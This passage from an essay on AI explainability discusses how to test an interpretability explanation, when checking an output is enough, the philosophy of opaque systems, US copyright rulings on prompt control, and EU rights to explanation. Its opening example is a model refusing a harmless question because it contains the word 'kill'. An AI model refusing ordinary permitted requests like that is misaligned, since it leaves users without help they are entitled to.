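Suppose the researcher now tells the user, more carefully, that the model took the word "kill" as a sign of violence, which activated its danger feature and led it to refuse. We can reasonably ask four things of an explanation like this.

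- It should predict new cases. The model should also tend to refuse "How do I kill a frozen program?" and should answer "How do I turn off the lights in my room?" The researcher should write down her predictions before she runs the prompts.
- It should survive intervention. If she lowers the danger feature to its strength for the "turn off" version and leaves the request alone, the model should answer. If she raises it for the "turn off" version, the model should refuse. She should also check for other features that could have caused the refusal by themselves.
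- It should state how much of the computation it covers. She might report that the connections she has named account for 60% of the difference in score between refusing and answering on this prompt, and that she hasn't explained the rest.
- The person who needs it should be able to understand it. The user probably needs one sentence about the word "kill", while an engineer who has to prevent such refusals needs to know which layers and features are involved.

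It is hard for an explanation to be both complete and easy to understand. A list of 16,100 connections might cover most of the computation, but it would be useless to the user. She could easily understand a sentence about one word, though it may leave out a good deal. The researcher can still give her that sentence, as long as it comes with the caveats that it accounts for 60% of the difference and that the model might refuse a similar question for another reason.

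## When is control over the output enough, and when is an explanation needed?

A user whose chatbot refuses an innocent question can usually get an answer by rewording it, without any explanation of the refusal. Whether this control is enough depends mainly on whether anyone can check the result without knowing how the system produced it, but also on whether the person who controls the output is the person it affects.

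### Four results and how to check them

| Result | What someone can check | What a hidden reason could spoil | Who is owed an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter to a landlord | Tone, facts and legal claims | Very little | Nobody, beyond what the letter says |
| Code with tests | Results on the tested inputs, and the code itself | Results on other inputs, and security | Whoever relies on the program |
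| A medical suggestion | Sometimes the diagnosis, but often only later | Care for patients unlike those in the studies | The patient, and the doctor who acts on it |
| A refused loan | Whether the bank had the facts right | The fairness of the refusal | The applicant, and the regulator |

Suppose the model adds to the letter that section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes landlords responsible for repairing the heating. This is true for most short leases in England, and the tenant can look it up. Once she has, she doesn't need to know why the model included it. If she doesn't look it up, she is trusting the process that produced the claim.

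A programmer is in a similar position but has more to check. Suppose she asks for a function that identifies leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. More tests would help. If a function failed on 1% of inputs, the chance that it would pass on 300 randomly chosen inputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 passes are good evidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar inputs, but little evidence against a fault that appears on one input in a million, which is the kind an attacker would want.

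The programmer can also read the code, because it consists of rules in a language she knows. Although the model that wrote it is a black box, she can find the missing rule about centuries without knowing why the model left it out. This is an advantage of using a black box to write software, though it shrinks when the code is 50,000 lines long.

If a model suggests that a patient has an underactive thyroid, the doctor can order a blood test, and the result won't depend on how the model arrived at the suggestion. But if the model suggests that a mole is harmless and needs no biopsy, a doctor who follows the advice skips the test that could show it was wrong.

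The loan is the hardest case. The bank can count defaults among the people it approved, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were mistakes. The applicant also has no control over the program. The bank's staff can set it to approve 60% or 70% of applicants, but that doesn't explain to a refused applicant why she was turned down.

### Is a good track record enough?

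The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about whether a system has proved accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Medicine already largely works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it reduces pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium steadies mood.

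Some treatments with convincing explanations have killed people. In the late 1980s, a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack found more deaths among the patients who took them. The drugs had seemed certain to save lives because these irregular heartbeats are a warning sign.

A system that is accurate in a study can still be dangerous in use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), the researchers decided against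 using a neural network, although it was more accurate, because it might have learned the same thing about asthma, or something just as bad that nobody had noticed.

Checking the predictions against more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions were right. They would have become wrong only when a hospital acted on them and sent asthma patients home.

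London has a good answer, which is to test the decision as well as the prediction. Researchers could assign some hospitals at random to use the system and compare the death rates. London also insists that doctors should use a system only for the task it was validated for. But a trial of the pneumonia model would have risked patients' lives to discover a flaw that any doctor could have spotted by reading one rule. So a good trial can justify using a black box, but knowing something about how the system works can keep researchers from running a harmful one.

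### Should the model be simple instead?

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist whose work on COMPAS came up earlier, thinks people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if a readable model will do. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it.

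Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data come in a table and each column means something, she finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these applies:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
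- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

That is the whole model, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which may draw on more than a hundred items of information. A defendant can compare the three rules with his own record and point out a mistake. With a hundred items and a secret formula, he may never learn that a clerk mistyped one of them. (He might also object to the rule about young men, which he could hardly do if he didn't know about it.)

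A bank that decides on loans using 20 fields from an application form would struggle to rebut Rudin's argument for interpretable models. Her argument is weaker for a system that reads scans or free text, because nobody has found a few simple rules that do the same job. Someone using an AI system to write a letter to a landlord doesn't need an interpretable model either.

A readable model also helps only if people read it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This suggests that giving a busy official a readable model will not be enough to catch its errors. It doesn't undermine Rudin's case for letting defendants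 check their records, since a defendant has a strong reason to look closely.

### Are people any more transparent?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who demand a detailed account of an algorithm's internal workings are applying a double standard. A judge's stated reasons leave out most of what went on in her head, and some may be rationalisations, but we don't ask to examine her brain. Juries usually give no reasons at all. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should instead ask for the kind of reasons we expect from each other.

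No loan applicant has ever been entitled to know a bank manager's private reasoning, but a manager who is prejudiced against a certain district affects only applicants at that branch. A program with the same prejudice will apply it at every branch, and if other banks buy the program too, applicants will face the same prejudice there.

A judge's reasons also commit her to treating later similar cases the same way or explaining why not, and a higher court can overturn her if the reasons are bad. Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1 did not commit it to doing the next sum that way.

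Programs are also easier to test than people. Anyone with access to a bank's program can rerun it with different names on the forms, as the employer did with her CVs, but nobody can rerun a bank manager's decisions that way. This may make it reasonable to hold programs to a higher standard. If so, the higher standard should concern testing, and Zerilli and colleagues could accept it without asking for an explanation of the program's activations.

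### What a careful user can add

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person can use an opaque system responsibly without fully understanding it, but she needs good judgment, a sound character and a basic knowledge of what the system does. They write mainly about soldiers but mean the argument to apply to other fields, including medicine.

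In one example, a security service uses an opaque program to flag possible threats, and it flags somebody who is unarmed. A staff member checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same program controlled an autonomous weapon, the mistake could be fatal, and there might be nobody able to stop it.

The example supports their view, but it depends heavily on the video. The member of staff doesn't have to know why the program flagged the man, because she can see that he is unarmed. A loan officer reviewing a refused application can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. However wise she is, she has little to check the program's answer against except the form that the program used. Wood and Rebera also describe judgment as a finite resource, and an officer with 200 refusals to review in a morning will run out of it.

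Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, sets a higher standard for scientists. He adapts an account of "meaningful human control" that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018 for systems such as autonomous weapons. On Ratti's version, scientists control a method to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- Tracking: the method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
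- Tracing: at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its result, in terms that the field accepts.

Ratti illustrates tracking and tracing with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current benchmarks (tracking) and can tell how the final result came about (tracing). Both can fail with a neural network. If a network labels a scan "cancer" because of some non-medical mark in the image, its answers may be accurate, but they don't depend on anything a doctor would accept as evidence. Nobody can rule this out without knowing what the network is using.

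Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, and he disagrees with Humphreys, who feared that machine learning would push human scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks scientists who can't interpret what a network has learned can still keep meaningful control over other important parts of their work. For instance, a psychiatrist can decide that a program should measure the thickness of the brain's cortex and defend that choice to colleagues, but she can't do the same for a measure the network learned by itself.

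Ratti's definition of control includes understanding, which a person does not need in order to reword a prompt until the answer looks right. Someone who fully controlled a chatbot in Ratti's sense would not be facing a black box, but almost nobody has that kind of control. A biologist can still steer a model by refining her prompts until it produces a plausible hypothesis. That hypothesis may be worth testing, and she can test it in the laboratory by methods she can track and trace.

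### Do prompts control the picture?

The arguments so far assume that a user has some useful degree of control over the output. Officials in the United States have questioned that assumption because copyright there depends on such control. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, who must contribute more than an idea. Anyone may use the idea of a cat reading a newspaper, but copyright protects the expression of that idea in a particular picture, with its lines, colours and composition.

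The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to count as authors of AI-generated output, such as a picture. In its technical background, the report noted that some observers describe AI as a "black box" and that even experts have a limited ability to understand or predict what a particular model will do.

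Officials gave Google's Gemini a long prompt that asked for a photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also specified fog, lighting, the placement of the subject and "highly detailed wood". Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe, but not the detailed wood. It filled in details the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. When the officials ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

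Some people who wrote to the Office argued that revising a prompt repeatedly solves this problem. One compared it to a painter adding paint until the picture matches her vision. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild and wrote that a user who revises and resubmits prompts is "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them, and the final picture reflects her acceptance of the system's interpretation.

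Revising a prompt is only partly like rolling dice again. Another roll doesn't change the odds, but a revised prompt often makes the desired result more likely, though it may still take several tries. When researchers asked image generators for more objects, they generally got more, even if they rarely got the exact number.

Randomness may not be essential to the Copyright Office's argument. Some image generators let a user fix the "seed", the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. Epstein, Feirman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* that the Office did not think this gave the user enough control either, since the system doesn't guarantee perfect consistency. A better reason might be that even if a prompt produces the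 same cat each time, the user still didn't choose its pose or face.

The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that the issue is the degree of human control, not how predictable the result is. It gave the example of Jackson Pollock, who could not predict where every drop of paint would land but chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them. It also acknowledged that future tools might give users enough control to change its conclusion.

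### More than 600 prompts

The best-known test of this reasoning is the lawsuit *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts that Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney generated four pictures each time. He picked one, asked for variations, then edited his favourite in Photoshop and increased its resolution.

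The Office was willing to register Allen's own edits if he gave up any claim to the picture Midjourney had generated. He declined, the Office refused to register the work, and he sued.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the plaintiff's 624 attempts to get an image from Midjourney as evidence against him. The government's lawyers argue that copyright doesn't reward effort, and that someone who has to keep trying until an acceptable picture appears isn't determining what the picture looks like. They also find no evidence in the record that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one.

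At four pictures per prompt, Allen's 624 prompts produced 2,496 pictures. If his rewording had had no effect, and only one picture in a thousand was good enough, he would still have had a 92% chance of finding at least one. His persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether he was in control. The best evidence would be the prompts themselves, but Allen refused to disclose them, on the grounds that this could be like "explaining a magic trick".

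The Office had to rely on other people's prompts instead. One user had asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears. Of the four bunnies it produced, several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney warned users in its instructions at the time that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

These examples date from around 2022, and the government's lawyers acknowledge that the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. A user of those tools can keep the bunny and lower its ears. This gives her a much better argument for control than 624 fresh attempts would, so a decision against Allen might not settle the question for her.

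According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it appears settled that the courts will not recognise Midjourney as the author, now that the Supreme Court has declined to hear an earlier case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. How much a person can claim is still undecided. Myers's *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (2026) describes Allen's case as still pending, with each side asking the judge to decide in its favour without a trial.

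### The photographer and the engineer

Allen compares himself to a photographer, arguing that the camera captures and develops the photograph, "yet no one would dispute the photographer's authorship" (quoted in Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*).

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light and shade. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that decision but argues that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts is comparable. It sees him as more like a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions, and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

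Both sides are arguing about how much of the picture Allen determined, and neither argument depends on whether he knew how Midjourney works. Sarony could have been the author of his portrait without knowing the chemistry that fixed it on the plate, and most people who take photographs today couldn't explain what happens inside their phones. If a future image generator followed every instruction exactly, its user could have a good claim to be the author without knowing how it did so.

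An engineer at Midjourney might know far more than Allen about how the system turns noise into pictures, but if she typed "white bunny" and took the first result, that knowledge wouldn't make her the picture's author.

Critics and officials sometimes confuse controlling an output with being able to explain it. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Gans summarises the Office's worry that users don't quite know what they will get, why they get it, or whether they can get it again. The "why" doesn't belong on the list, although the Office is partly to blame for the confusion. It wrote that someone who hires a human artist can oversee, direct and "understand" the artist's contributions, and it called the varying pictures interpretations by "the black box of the AI system". Opacity may help explain why users find it hard to control a picture, but the Office's stated reason for denying them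 copyright is their lack of control.

### What European law entitles people to know

Allen wants credit for an output. People harmed by an automated decision are more likely to want to know the reason for it, and European Union law gives some of them a right to an explanation.

A phone company refused a customer in Austria a mobile contract costing ten euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court in Vienna asked the EU's Court of Justice what that phrase means.

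On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It held that a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

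An explanation of how the inputs affected a decision can satisfy the GDPR. If a credit agency tests its program and finds that a rejected customer would have passed with an income 3,000 euros higher, or with one fewer recent change of address, it could tell her so without describing any internal mechanism. This would be possible even if the program were a neural network with billions of weights. Printing out the weights would be useless to her and would not meet the agency's duty.

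The word "actually" means, though, that a lender couldn't just send each customer a plausible reason from a chatbot. It would have to confirm the reason by changing the data and running the program again. Even then, changing one item at a time could miss something that mattered, as with the job applicant who had both a gap in employment and too little experience.

A company can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. The Court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

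Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, so the right covers the loan and the employer's CVs, but not the letter or ordinary code. It also leaves out much of medicine, because the Act deals with AI in medical devices elsewhere, although Annex III does include systems for emergency triage.

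The organisation that used the system, such as the bank, has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation can apply even if a person made the final decision, unlike the GDPR's right, which generally doesn't. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, for the systems in Annex III, and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems,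 and the rules that define them appear to be among those postponed, so an applicant probably can't count on it before December 2027.

An account of the inputs would satisfy much of Article 86, but probably not all of it. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her income and two missed payments led to the refusal. These may well be the main elements of the decision. The bank would still have to explain what part the program played, for instance whether it only recommended a refusal, whether the loan officer was free to disagree, and what else the officer considered. The bank can answer those questions from its own procedures, even if it rents the model from another company and has never seen its weights.
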